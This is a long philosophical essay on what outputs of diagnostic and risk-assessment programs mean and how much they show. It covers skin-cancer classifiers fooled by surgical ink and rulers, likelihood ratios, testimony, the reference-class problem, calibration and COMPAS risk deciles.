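Unlike evolution, engineers can write down what their product is for, and regulators make them do so. This removes much of the vagueness, but it also brings human intentions back into a theory that was supposed to depend on them less. The prankster who made the screen read "Guilty of murder" had intentions too, but they changed only the text. The company's purpose determined which photographs it collected, how it tested the program and where it put the cut-off. A theory can therefore count only the intentions that shaped how the system works.

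Some vagueness will remain, but not all of it matters. There may be no fact about whether "Investigate Further" means only cancer or also includes severely atypical moles, but a doctor should refer patients with either.

### When the task changes

A program's function can change while the words on its screen stay the same. In their last chapter, Cappelen and Dever describe a program that starts as a detector of loan defaults and, with further training, becomes a detector of costly defaults.

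Suppose a man owes the last $300 on a car loan and is about to stop paying. The original program would have flagged him, but the retrained one doesn't because the bank would lose so little. A loan officer who learned the system years ago sees no flag and wrongly concludes that he will pay. It isn't obvious that the program is also wrong.

If the first training permanently fixed the flag's content, the missing flag is an error, and the bank made its program worse at its task by training it to do what the bank wanted. That is hard to accept. A follower of Kripke can avoid this conclusion, because words can change what they refer to. "Madagascar" seems to have named part of the African mainland before Europeans misunderstood it and used it for the island. Enough retraining could likewise attach an old flag to a new property. The functional theory avoids the conclusion more directly. On that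 theory, the bank gave the program a different task, which it did correctly when it didn't flag the man, and the loan officer made the mistake by relying on an old manual.

If the bank retrains the program every week and each time gives slightly more weight to the money lost, the flag's meaning can change even though there is no particular day on which it did. That is a practical problem for the loan officer, who has to know how to read the flag this morning.

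Sometimes the change happens without anyone deciding on it, as with the drifting cancer detector that Cappelen and Dever also discuss. For example, a mole program might keep learning from the clinics that use it, while busy clinics report only the cancers that needed urgent treatment. Over several years, the program stops flagging slow-growing cancers. It is more natural to say that the program has become unreliable than that "low risk" now means "no urgent cancer here", even though its recent training suggests the new meaning. Nobody gave the program a new task, and the company still sells it, and doctors still use it, to find skin cancer.

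"Low risk" beside a slow-growing cancer will mislead a doctor whether the output is false or has changed its meaning and is true. The company must repair the program if the output is false, but if the meaning has changed, the program is working and the company must rewrite the instructions instead.

### The label and the target

Training labels are usually a substitute for what people want to know. A network trained on dermatologists' labels, as SkinVision's was, learns to predict what a dermatologist would say, so its outputs might be about dermatologists' opinions instead of cancer.

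Suppose a program prints "Low risk" for a melanoma that looks harmless and that most dermatologists would label benign. The output is true if it is about what dermatologists would say, but false if it is about cancer. The patient will certainly think it was false.

Kripke's account supports the patient. A dermatologist who labels a photograph "malignant" is making a claim about the mole, and her word already refers to a disease that she could misdiagnose. The program learns the word with that meaning, and it learns her mistakes too. The program's function supports the same reading, because the company built it to find skin cancer, not to survey dermatologists. So the output is about cancer, although the evidence behind it is dermatologists' opinion. A company that reports 95% agreement with its labels has measured how well the program imitates dermatologists, which doesn't show that it detects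 95% of cancers.

A program trained on biopsy results learns from more direct evidence of disease, but that evidence still depends on people's judgements. A pathologist examines a slice of tissue and decides what it is, and pathologists can disagree about borderline moles. Doctors also biopsy only the lesions that worry them. The training data therefore includes few of the moles that nobody thought worth removing, so the program may do badly on them, though its output for such a mole is still about cancer.

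Recidivism tools raise a harder version of the question because an arrest record describes what the police did, not whether the person committed a crime. If the police arrest an innocent man, the court's database correctly records an arrest, so there is no mislabelled case to discount, as there is when a dermatologist calls a melanoma benign. The records would link the score to arrests even if every arrest had been a mistake.

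The Public Safety Assessment openly predicts arrests. But suppose another tool prints "high risk of reoffending" although its makers measured reoffending by counting arrests. Two men behave identically, but one lives where the police stop far more people. He has a longer record and is more likely to be arrested again, so he gets a higher score. Both scores may be accurate as predictions of arrest, but at least one is wrong as a prediction of crime.

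The history of the scores supports reading them as forecasts of arrest, but their function supports reading them as forecasts of crime, since a court that buys such a tool wants to know who will commit one. Cappelen and Dever's principle probably favours the first reading, because a judge who adopts it can gain knowledge from the score, which the makers checked against arrests, whereas a judge who reads the score as a forecast of crime forms a belief that nobody has tested. If the score is a forecast of arrest, the tool's number is fine but the words beside it are wrong. The makers could defend the words by showing that arrests track crime equally well in both men's neighbourhoods, which would take evidence from outside the arrest records.

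### Borrowed words

This theory may seem unnecessary when a screen displays plain English. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, which uses the language model GPT-3 as its example, raises the option that ordinary linguistic conventions fix the meaning of a system's sentences just as they fix the meaning of ours. The alternative would start from how training on an enormous body of text set the model's weights. If conventions are enough, "malignant" on the doctor's screen means what it means in her textbook, because the same conventions give both their meaning.

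Most people want a score's content to be something that can be false, and borrowed meaning meets that requirement. It works for the mole program as long as the words on the screen match what the makers trained the program to detect. When they don't match, relying on conventions alone gives odd results. The output of the prankster's program would really be an accusation of murder, and a score checked only against arrests would be about crime because somebody typed "reoffending". Conventions about words also can't give meaning to a device that shows only a red light. A manual could supply the words, but two manuals could disagree, and someone would then have to find out which one described the device correctly.

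A sensible compromise is to take the claim from the words on the screen, and to use the system's history and function to find out what its outputs track. A good tool is one whose outputs track what the words claim. Cappelen and Dever want more than this, and they have not become more cautious since. In *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen lists "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs" among their later joint papers.

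Critics of Cappelen and Dever have mostly turned to chatbots, about which the two now make much larger claims, including that ChatGPT means what it says. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophical views have built-in assumptions about human beings, but objects that Cappelen and Dever leave some important questions unexplored. It also discusses cases in which a doctor accidentally says something they didn't mean. Such cases already show that words can say something no one means, so nobody needs to make as strong a claim about risk scores.

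A score can also have content without anyone asserting it. "This mole is malignant" has the same content in a diagnosis, in a novel and after the word "if", but only the doctor who gives the diagnosis has committed herself to its truth. Cappelen and Dever distinguish content from assertion, and their account of predication allows a program to apply "high risk" to an applicant without asserting that the applicant is high risk. A doctor may therefore fully understand a program's output about her patient and have no reason yet to believe it. To be entitled to act on it, she needs either evidence that the program is usually right or a person who will take responsibility for the output.

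## Outputs as instrument readings and as testimony

A doctor who only wants evidence may not need a diagnostic program's output to mean anything. If engineers train a network until a light comes on for most malignant moles and few harmless ones, a doctor who knows its record can take the light as a sign of cancer without asking whether it means "malignant" or means nothing. The light could be useful to her in the same way that a rash is.

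Cappelen and Dever use the name "No-Content-Just-Evidence" for the view that a tool's output is evidence but has no content. In their last chapter they consider the objection that Alfred, a character in their dialogue, should have defended this view. He came close when he said a bank should take a credit score into account because it comes from a "highly reliable piece of software". But he would have had to give up his claim that it doesn't matter what the doctor learns. The light can inform her even if it has no content, because if she takes it as a sign of cancer, it changes what she believes about the mole and so affects her decision.

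### What the network reacts to

Cappelen and Dever think the evidence view deserves exploration but doubt that it works. Their example is a network trained on two piles of photographs, one of stop signs and one of other things, until a light blinks only for the first pile. On the evidence view, this network is a reliable detector of stop signs, and they ask what entitles anyone to treat it as one.

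The network reacts to some pattern in each photograph, which Cappelen and Dever call S. S is probably too complicated for anyone to state. The training shows only that most photographs in the first pile have S and most in the second don't, and many other patterns would have separated the piles equally well. Training usually involves some randomness, so two networks trained on the same photographs can sort new ones differently, which suggests that they react to different patterns. The light is a good indicator of stop signs only if S still tends to occur with stop signs in new photographs, and the training alone gives little reason to expect that.

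Adversarial images are pictures altered slightly to defeat a network, for example by sticking coloured tape to an object or adding a layer of pixels too faint to see. A person still recognises a stop sign altered in this way, but the network's success rate falls sharply. Networks that classify skin images have the same weakness. Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025), in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, reduced the accuracy of such networks without access to their inner workings.

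Cappelen and Dever add that a defender of the evidence view can't call these results mistakes. The network can make a mistake only if it was supposed to detect stop signs, and the view was meant to avoid that assumption. But the defender can call the light misleading, because it came on for a harmless mole. Specificity measures how often that happens, and anyone who has decided to use the light to look for cancer can calculate it.

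The objection about S is also weaker than it seems. Every instrument reacts to something other than what its user wants to know. A mercury thermometer reacts to the expansion of mercury, and a nurse can use it to detect a fever because the fever warms the mercury. Suppose that cancer makes a mole's edge ragged and its colour uneven, and that S is some pattern of raggedness and colour that nobody could put into words. The cancer then causes S, and S causes the light. Cappelen and Dever treat the connection between S and the light as a rival to the connection between cancer and the light, but here the first is part of the second. Their objection is much more serious when something other than cancer causes S.

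Adversarial images are a weak reason to distrust a program in an ordinary clinic, because someone had to search for them. They prove that misleading images exist, but not that a doctor will come across one. Nurses still use thermometers even though a patient can fake a reading of 40 degrees by dipping one in hot tea.

### Ink and rulers

Doctors often lay a ruler beside a suspicious mole or mark it with purple ink before a biopsy. A network can learn to react to the ruler or ink in a photograph, which can make its output misleading.

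*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network already on the European market as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking the skin with surgical ink. Without ink, the network flagged 22 of the melanomas and 17 of the 107 harmless moles. With ink, it flagged all 23 melanomas but also 58 harmless moles. When the researchers cropped out the ink, the network again flagged every melanoma, but only three harmless moles. They suspected that the melanomas in the training images had more ink on them than the harmless moles did.

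Winkler, Sies and colleagues did a similar experiment with rulers on Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial program. They digitally added scale bars of six designs to photographs of 130 moles. Without a bar, the program's specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it to between zero and 43.9%. At zero, the program flags every harmless mole, so a doctor learns nothing from a flag.

An older experiment is more famous but harder to interpret. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, covered moles with black boxes that hid about 70% of each picture and trained networks on what was left. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random malignant case gets a higher score than a random benign one. Guessing gives 50%, and a network given only black pictures scored the same. The networks given the margins beat even the 67% scored in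 a separate study by 157 German dermatologists, who could see the moles.

The comparison with dermatologists is loose because they judged different photographs. The networks had only the margins to learn from, so their success shows that the margins contain clues to the diagnosis, but not that an ordinary skin program, which sees the whole mole, would use those clues. The ink and ruler experiments are better evidence on that point because the researchers took a finished program and changed only the picture.

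Developers have known about the problem for years but haven't eliminated it. Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, used an image generator to add one artifact at a time to skin pictures. They found that melanoma classifiers were especially sensitive to ink, rulers and patches across three image collections. Networks trained on whole images did better than networks trained on the background alone, so the mole itself does matter. *CAMEO* (2026) still lists reliance on rulers and dark corners among the limitations of current skin classifiers. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, have marked where ink, hair, rulers and dark corners appear in ISIC 2019, a public set of training images for these classifiers.

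The weakness also appears in general-purpose models that accept both pictures and text. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFlamingo, a small family of research models. They checked tens of thousands of words to find which visual ideas pushed one model's answer toward "malignant". The list included "tattoo" and a medical term for bleeding under the skin. The researchers looked at the pictures associated with these words and saw purple ink. When they drew purple dots on computer-generated pictures of skin, the model's probability for "malignant" went up.

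After the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, the dots still raised the probability on dark skin but no longer on light skin. A doctor who tested such a model with one prompt would therefore not know how reliable it was with another.

Cappelen and Dever suspected that no human mind could grasp S. That may be true of the whole pattern, but Janizek and colleagues found an important part of it. This was difficult because the closest available words were wrong, and only the experiment with the dots confirmed that ink was responsible.

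Ink has some value as evidence, because doctors mark the moles that worry them and their worries are often justified. A network that only detected ink would do better than guessing on any collection marked this way. A medical student could learn something from its output, but the doctor who drew the marks would only be getting her own suspicion back. If she took it for a second opinion, she would count that suspicion twice. Whether an output is evidence for a reader therefore depends on what that reader already knows.

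### Testing instead of understanding

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing that a mole is malignant without knowing what S is, provided that the program is usually right. Medicine already works this way to some extent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

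Reliabilists can also reply that Cappelen and Dever should have looked for a reason to trust the network in how the finished program performs on new cases, rather than in its training. A company can run the program on patients whose pictures weren't used in training, compare its outputs with biopsies, and count the errors. If S often occurs without cancer, or cancer without S, the error count will be high.

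A large test on patients similar to future patients is a good reason to expect similar results for them, unless we give up on learning from experience altogether. Like training, the test shows only that S and cancer went together in the cases tested, but every drug trial has the same limitation.

It is hard to know which patients and photographs are alike. The 2019 researchers measured a specificity of 84.1% on photographs without ink. That figure was correct, but a doctor who relied on it in a clinic that used ink would have been badly wrong, since specificity there might be 45.8%. We therefore can't say that a program is reliable without saying how people use it.

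Someone who understands how an instrument works can often predict where it will fail. Mercury freezes at about minus 39 degrees, so an engineer can tell without a trial that a mercury thermometer won't work in the coldest part of a Siberian winter. A doctor who doesn't know what her program reacts to has to rely on tests that use ink, rulers and other things found in her clinic. An accurate explanation of the output might help her, but a reliabilist would say she can be justified without one under conditions that somebody has tested.

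Cappelen and Dever end their discussion by guessing that a good theory of evidence and reliability would come very close to being a theory of content. This is plausible, because nobody can call a program reliable without saying what it is reliable about and in what conditions, which is much like saying what it is for. But the two theories would differ in some cases. Suppose doctors noticed that a mole program also gave high scores to patients with some rare blood disease. They could reasonably treat a high score as evidence of that disease, although nobody designed the program to find it and the disease isn't part of the score's content.

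### How much a positive output shows

Simple arithmetic also supports the evidence view. The likelihood ratio of a positive output is the tool's sensitivity divided by the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. A program with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity flags 90% of cancers and 30% of harmless moles. The ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so a cancer is three times as likely as a harmless mole to be flagged.

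The ratio determines how far a doctor should change her mind, but what she should believe in the end also depends on how likely cancer was before she used the program. The table covers 1,000 patients, each with one mole, in two clinics that use this program. The first is a family doctor's clinic, where 5% of the moles are malignant, and the second is a specialist's, where 20% are.

| | Family doctor | Specialist |
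|---|---|---|
| Malignant moles | 50 | 200 |
| Malignant moles flagged | 45 | 180 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 285 | 240 |
| Share of flagged moles that are malignant | 45 of 330, about 14% | 180 of 420, about 43% |

Using odds is quicker. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 19, or 3 chances in 22, which is about 14%. The specialist starts at odds of 1 to 4 and ends at 3 to 4, or 3 chances in 7.

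Both doctors see the same output from the same program, but the family doctor should conclude that the mole is probably harmless but worth a referral, while the specialist should think the chance of cancer is nearly even. Either doctor would be misreading the output if she took it to mean "this is cancer".

A negative output also has a likelihood ratio. The program leaves 10% of cancers and 70% of harmless moles unflagged, so the odds that an unflagged mole is cancer are a seventh of what they were before the test. The chance of cancer drops to less than 1% in the first clinic and to about 3.4% in the second.

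The same calculation gives a positive output in the 2019 study a likelihood ratio of about 6 without ink and about 1.8 with it. On the cropped pictures the ratio was about 36, though that figure is based on only three false alarms. The ratio for DermaSensor's "Investigate Further" was about 1.2, which is why the label gave doctors so little information.

All of this would still hold if the output were a red light instead of a sentence, so the output doesn't need to have content. But the program does have to perform equally well in both clinics, which may not be true. The harmless moles that a family doctor refers to a specialist are probably the ones that look most like cancer, so the program may wrongly flag more than 30% of them.

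### Whether a tool can vouch for anything

When a consultant tells a doctor, "That's a melanoma," her word is also evidence. With enough biopsies, someone could calculate a likelihood ratio from her record too. But she has vouched for the diagnosis, so the doctor and the patient can both blame her if she didn't examine the mole properly.

Philosophers disagree about whether a consultant's vouching for a diagnosis gives the doctor any further reason to believe it. One view, which goes back to David Hume, is that we believe what people tell us because experience has taught us how far we can rely on them. On that view, a consultant is a kind of instrument, and it matters little whether a program's output counts as testimony. Others think that a person who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives you a reason to believe her that a thermometer can't provide.

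If the second view is right, a program can be extremely accurate and still not give the doctor what the consultant gives her. It can neither lie to her nor be honest with her, and a hospital that switches it off for being inaccurate isn't punishing it. She can rely on it as she relies on the refrigerator that stores her vaccines. If the refrigerator fails overnight, she will be annoyed, but she normally won't feel betrayed.

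People can vouch for a diagnostic program. Railway passengers who read a printed timetable are trusting the railway company, which is responsible for what it prints. A company that sells a skin program is also responsible for the sensitivity and specificity it advertises. But the company vouches only for how often the program is right, and nobody there has seen this patient's mole. SkinVision goes further by having dermatologists check every high-risk case, because a dermatologist who has looked at the picture can vouch for that particular result.

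The same distinction applies in court. The researchers who built the Public Safety Assessment can answer for the statistics behind a score of 5, but they have never met the 21-year-old defendant. A pretrial officer who has interviewed him and tells the judge that he will return for trial is personally responsible for that claim.

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that programs of this kind don't fit the traditional idea of an instrument very well. The makers of a traditional instrument choose the rule that turns what it registers into a measurement, and they can justify that rule from physics, whereas a program learns its rule from data. The learned rule depends on which examples the program's makers collected and how they set up the training, and users often can't inspect either. Some of the reasoning that scientists used to do after taking a measurement now happens inside the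 instrument. Žliobaitė thinks this blurs the line between instruments and agents, although she doesn't credit the program with intentions or understanding.

It seems best to treat the output of a skin-diagnosis program trained on dermatologists' labels as an instrument reading when deciding how much to believe it. The output resembles an expert's opinion more than a thermometer reading does, but none of those dermatologists has said anything about the patient being diagnosed, and the doctor can't question them.

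### When the doctor disagrees

Suppose a doctor thinks a mole is harmless and a diagnostic program flags it. If a colleague disagreed with her, she would ask him why. He might point to a patch of blue that she had missed. She might tell him that the patient had caught the mole on a door the day before, which might change his mind. The program has only the picture, in which a scratched mole may look much like a bleeding melanoma, so the doctor has to account for the injury herself.

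If the program is an instrument, the sensible first step is to check how she used it. She can look for ink or a ruler in the picture, crop them out, and run the program again. If she finds that something regularly distorts the scores, she may be able to correct for it. In the ink study, specificity fell by almost half, but the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised scores while leaving most melanomas above most harmless moles. A clinic that could not avoid ink might therefore recover much of the accuracy by using a higher cut-off for marked moles. A different cut-off would not have helped with the worst of the rulers, which reduced the AUC to 0.520, barely better than chance.

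If she finds nothing wrong with the picture, following whichever of them is more accurate is still a poor rule, as an example from the specialist's clinic shows. The program again has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the doctor's own figures are 80% and 80%. We assume for now that her errors are unrelated to the program's. Among 1,000 patients, 228 will have moles that the program flags and she thinks harmless, and 36 of these will be malignant. Another 128 will have moles that worry her but that the program does not flag, and 16 of these will be malignant.

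The chance of cancer is about 16% in the first group and 12.5% in the second. A doctor who always followed the program would miss 16 cancers in the second group, and one who always followed her own judgement would miss 36 in the first. Most of the moles in both groups are harmless, but few patients would want to ignore a one-in-eight chance of cancer. A doctor does better to treat the disagreement as evidence and ask how often moles that produce the same disagreement turn out to be malignant.

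In this example, when the doctor and the program both indicate cancer, they are right 75% of the time, but only because each adds information that the other lacks. If the same dark, crusty growths cause both to make mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the program is responding to the dark colour that had already worried the doctor, its output should hardly change her mind. A hospital can measure how much the program adds by having doctors record their own opinion before they see the output, then comparing both with the biopsy results.

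## What a score says about one patient or defendant

A mole that scores 73% for malignancy is either malignant or not. The score is based on other people's moles, so it gives the doctor information about a group, but her patient wants to know about himself. A defendant can make the same objection to a risk score, because it is based on other people, who may have done things he never will.

### Two tools and one defendant

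Suppose a court keeps records of 1,000 past defendants, and two companies build tools from them. One tool uses only a defendant's age, and the other uses only whether he has four or more convictions. The table shows how many defendants in each group reoffended.

| | Four or more convictions | Fewer than four | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 35 of 100 (35%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
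| 40 or under | 55 of 100 (55%) | 155 of 500 (31%) | 210 of 600 (35%) |
| All | 90 of 200 (45%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 290 of 1,000 (29%) |

A 45-year-old man with five convictions now comes before the judge. The age tool prints 20% and the conviction tool prints 45%. Both tools are perfectly calibrated on these records, so neither company has made a mistake, and the judge can't use calibration to choose between the figures. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates alone don't determine which one applies to him.

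The natural comparison is with the 100 defendants who share both his age and his record, 35% of whom reoffended. But the judge could not have worked out that rate from the two tools. They would have given the same figures if it had been anything from zero to 80%, so choosing a figure halfway between theirs would be a guess.

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but each detail we add about a man, such as his job, his bad back or his brother in prison, narrows the group, and he is soon its only member. Roth and Tolbert (2025) explain in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that we have to include people who differ from him to have enough cases, and that we can choose them in many ways. Training a machine-learning model automates that choice but doesn't remove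 the need for it.

Roth and Tolbert also quote the philosopher Renée Bolinger's version of a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of the crowd were boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. One man was the only Canadian scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

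The figures together show that he paid. If he hadn't, the other nine scouts and the other two Canadians must all have paid, which makes eleven people, and only ten did. Courts seldom have such complete counts, but someone who looked at only one group would have missed the answer.

### Whether he has a risk of his own

In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference-class problem affects every major account of what probability is. He treated probabilities as fundamentally conditional, so a defendant's risk can be both "20% given his age" and "45% given his record", just as a house can be both north of the church and south of the station. But the judge still has to make one decision from two different figures. Hu (2024) notes in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that Hájek also expected little help from theories about the right reference class.

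According to *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), a doctor who treats the number as her own degree of belief instead of a fact about the patient still faces the reference class problem, because she has to know which facts should constrain her belief.

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) supposes that a forecaster has already given every individual a probability, and asks what we can learn about those probabilities from the outcomes. His main example is a weather forecaster in a place where it rains on half the days. If she always forecasts a 50% chance of rain, she is perfectly calibrated. But if it rains every second day, someone who checks only the odd-numbered days will find that it rained on all of them or on none, and her forecasts fail that check.

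In Dawid's strictest test, the checker can select days using anything the forecaster knew, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days. He shows that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass this test over an endless series, their forecasts must eventually become almost identical. Group frequencies therefore nearly determine the individual forecasts, even though nobody began by choosing a reference class.

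A forecaster could change her numbers for any finite list of people and still pass, so a court cannot use the test to determine a particular defendant's risk. There is also no general method that guarantees a pass.

The right number also depends on what the forecaster knows. It is 20% for someone who knows only that the man in the table is over 40, and 35% for someone who also knows he has a long record. The 20% is an average over older defendants with long records, at 35%, and those with short ones, at 15%. If the court recorded another fact about each person, the 35% would probably split into higher and lower rates too. A judge can believe that a sufficiently well-informed observer would predict everyone's behaviour with certainty and still be right to say 35%, because she doesn't have that observer's information.

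Court records don't show how risk is spread within a group. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) defines a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks. If 35 of 100 people reoffended, the records would look the same whether each person had a 35% chance of reoffending, or 35 were certain to reoffend and 65 never would.

Watching one man for a lifetime might not reveal his risk. Dawid describes an urn that holds one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red draws eventually settles, but it could settle anywhere, because early draws change the later odds. It may therefore end up far from one half, which was the chance of red on the first draw. Criminal careers may be a little like this, since each new offence can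 make the next one more likely.

Dawid advises someone assessing a prisoner called Cain for parole to use everything they know about Cain and people like him, and to name the odds at which they would bet on Cain committing a violent act. Others can then check the assessor's past forecasts against what happened. Dawid says they should not ask how close those forecasts came to the prisoners' "objective" risks, because he thinks no such risks exist.

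This gives the judge a way to use a fact that the tool didn't have. If an accident paralysed the defendant last month, 35% is no longer a reasonable figure for him, even though it was reasonable for people with his age and record. But she may find an exception in every case. Dawid warns that experts' confident judgements about individuals can be very far from valid, and that it may be worth restricting a forecast to a few simple facts so that people can test it. He suggests that a statute could list those facts.

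### What calibration guarantees

Hu disputes the common claim that if a tool is calibrated within racial groups, a given score "means the same thing" for everyone. She imagines a tool that gives a score of 8 to members of eight equally large groups, which differ by race, age and sex. The outcome occurs in 80% of the white people with that score, and also in 80% of the Black people, the 20-year-olds and the 35-year-olds. But it occurs in 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women.

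Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if the judge considers only her race or only her age, 67.5% if he considers only her sex, and 70% if he considers all three. The score is calibrated by race, which protects white and Black defendants from one kind of error, but that doesn't establish which of these figures the judge should believe for Emily.

Hu also points out, correctly, that only a perfect tool could be calibrated within every group, because for any imperfect tool we could define a group containing only the people it got wrong. But nobody could put Emily in such a group until after the outcome, so that group can't affect what the judge should believe today. Hu's objection is much stronger when the group is defined by something the judge knows, such as sex.

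Engineers can make a tool calibrated within many groups at once, which is called multicalibration. But *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) points out that two multicalibrated models can fit the data equally well and still disagree widely about many individuals.

Roth and Tolbert think such disagreements are useful. The two tools in the table differ by 25 points on every older defendant with a long record, and the court can count how many of those defendants reoffended. Since 35 of the 100 did, the age tool was 15 points too low and the conviction tool 10 points too high. Each company can correct its figures for that group, and they can then look for another group on which their tools disagree. If they keep doing this, they can't end up with two equally well-supported models that differ greatly about a large part of the population.

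This helps a hospital or court system that scores thousands of people, although it needs many cases with recorded outcomes. Roth and Tolbert accept that it doesn't help much with an unusual defendant. Two tools that have come to agree on 35% may both leave out the fact that matters most about him.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference-class problem isn't really a problem, because we can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups we are interested in. That works for an insurer, who knows which groups affect her profits. But in a courtroom, the two sides disagree about which group matters. If the defendant is a man over 40 with five convictions, the defence would like the judge to consider men over 40, and the prosecution would like her to consider men with five convictions.

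If a professional knows nothing relevant about a person beyond a well-calibrated score, the score gives the probability they should assign to that person's outcome. Dawid's example is a violence-risk guide with nine categories. If a forecaster knows only a person's category, her best forecast is the reoffending rate in that category. Judges and doctors nearly always know more, so they can treat the score as a starting point.

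### Ranks

A COMPAS score of 8 ranks a defendant's estimated risk against that of a comparison group. It does not mean the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending, and the same rank can correspond to a high or low chance depending on how risky the group is.

The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), which the vendor Northpointe wrote for the program's users, explains how COMPAS produces these ranks. Northpointe sorted the raw scores of a large sample of offenders, called the norm group, and divided them into ten parts of roughly equal size. A new person's decile is the part his raw score falls into. If he has a decile of 4, about 30% of the norm group looked less risky than he does and about 60% looked more risky.

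His decile therefore depends on who is in the norm group. The guide offers eight norm groups, four for men and four for women, drawn from prison or parole, jail, probation, or a mixture. People on probation tend to have lower raw scores than people in prison, so the same answers can put a man in a fairly low decile among prisoners and a fairly high one among probationers. According to the guide, a low decile in a norm group of very violent offenders would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence.

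The deciles also cover unequal ranges of raw scores. In the mixed norm group, the sixth decile of the general recidivism scale covers raw scores from about −0.2 to 0, while the tenth covers about 0.6 to 1.9. Two people who both score 10 can be further apart in raw score than two people who score 4 and 9.

Researchers can turn a risk rank into a probability only by tracking what happens to people with that rank. Police later rearrested about 9% of New York probationers in the lowest risk decile and 64% of those in the highest. A judge who assumed that people with a score of 10, the highest decile, were almost certain to be rearrested would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

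### How a number becomes "high"

On its main risk scales, COMPAS labels deciles 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". On its substance abuse scale, the labels are "unlikely", "probable" and "highly probable", and "highly probable" starts at decile 5. If a defendant scores 5 on both scales, COMPAS labels his risk of reoffending "medium" and his drug problem "highly probable", even though he is in the same decile on each.

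Agencies can also choose their own cut-offs. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) advises them to find their "comfort levels", and reports that rural justice systems generally tolerate less risk than urban ones. A defendant who scores 7 might therefore be labelled high-risk in a rural county but not in a city, in which case the label would partly reflect the local tolerance for risk.

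Dividing scores into bands hides the differences within each band and exaggerates the differences at its edges. The Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3* gives the bands for a tool used in American federal prisons. A man's general risk of recidivism is labelled "low" if he scores 6 to 39 points and "medium" if he scores 40 to 54. A man with 39 points therefore gets the same label as a man with 6, but a different one from a man with 40. Someone who sees only the labels can't tell that the low band is more than twice as wide as the medium band.

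The nonprofit Partnership on AI warns that judges may assume ordered risk categories are similar in size and represent absolute levels of risk. Both assumptions would be wrong for COMPAS, because its "low" band covers four of the ten deciles and the deciles rank people relative to others. Police rearrested about 54% of the New York probationers labeled "high risk", a lower rate than the label suggests. They rearrested about 17% of those labeled "low", a rate that a cautious judge might not consider low.

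Psychologists distinguish between the verbatim form of information and its gist, the rough sense a person takes from it. The verbatim form of a COMPAS score might be "7", and the gist "worse than most". A busy judge may keep only the gist, which does no harm if it is accurate. Northpointe's guide describes the crudest reading of its bar charts as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good", which it calls simplistic but a good place to start. A judge who reads the chart this way understands the order of the scores but could easily be badly wrong about the size of the risk.

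The people who choose the words can prevent some of this by tying each word to a probability. Dawid mentions a 2013 report by the UN's climate panel in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, so a reader who forgets the numbers can look them up. The COMPAS labels are tied to deciles, so a judge who looks one up finds another rank, not a probability.

Another of Dawid's examples is a program that might report a man's likelihood of committing a violent act as between 20 and 32 percent, with a best estimate of 26. That range is most naturally read as uncertainty about a group's rate, which researchers estimated from a sample. With a larger sample, they could narrow it to between 25 and 27 without learning anything new about the man. "About 26 of every 100 people like him" expresses the same estimate, but is better because it prompts the judge to ask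 how those people are like him.

### Forecasts and verdicts

Courts also decide what people have already done, and a high probability may not be enough for that. The rodeo puzzle developed from a simpler case that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described in 1977. Suppose a rodeo's organiser knows only that 990 of the 1,000 spectators didn't pay, and sues a spectator chosen at random. Lawyers often take the standard of proof in a civil case to be a probability above 50%, and the probability that this man didn't pay is 99%. Yet it seems wrong to make him pay. If he has to, the organiser can win the same case against every spectator, including the ten who bought tickets.

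The odds alone can't explain this reluctance. Imagine another rodeo where half the crowd paid, and a steward who is right nine times out of ten testifies that he saw a man climb the fence. That makes it only 90% likely that the man didn't pay, but many courts would find against him.

One proposed explanation is that the steward's testimony has the right causal connection with the act, because he reports that the man climbed the fence as a result of seeing him do it. The size of the unpaid crowd has no such connection with any particular spectator. A related proposal is based on what would have happened if the man had bought a ticket. The steward would probably have had nothing to report, but the organiser would have counted 989 unpaid spectators instead of 990 and sued the man anyway.

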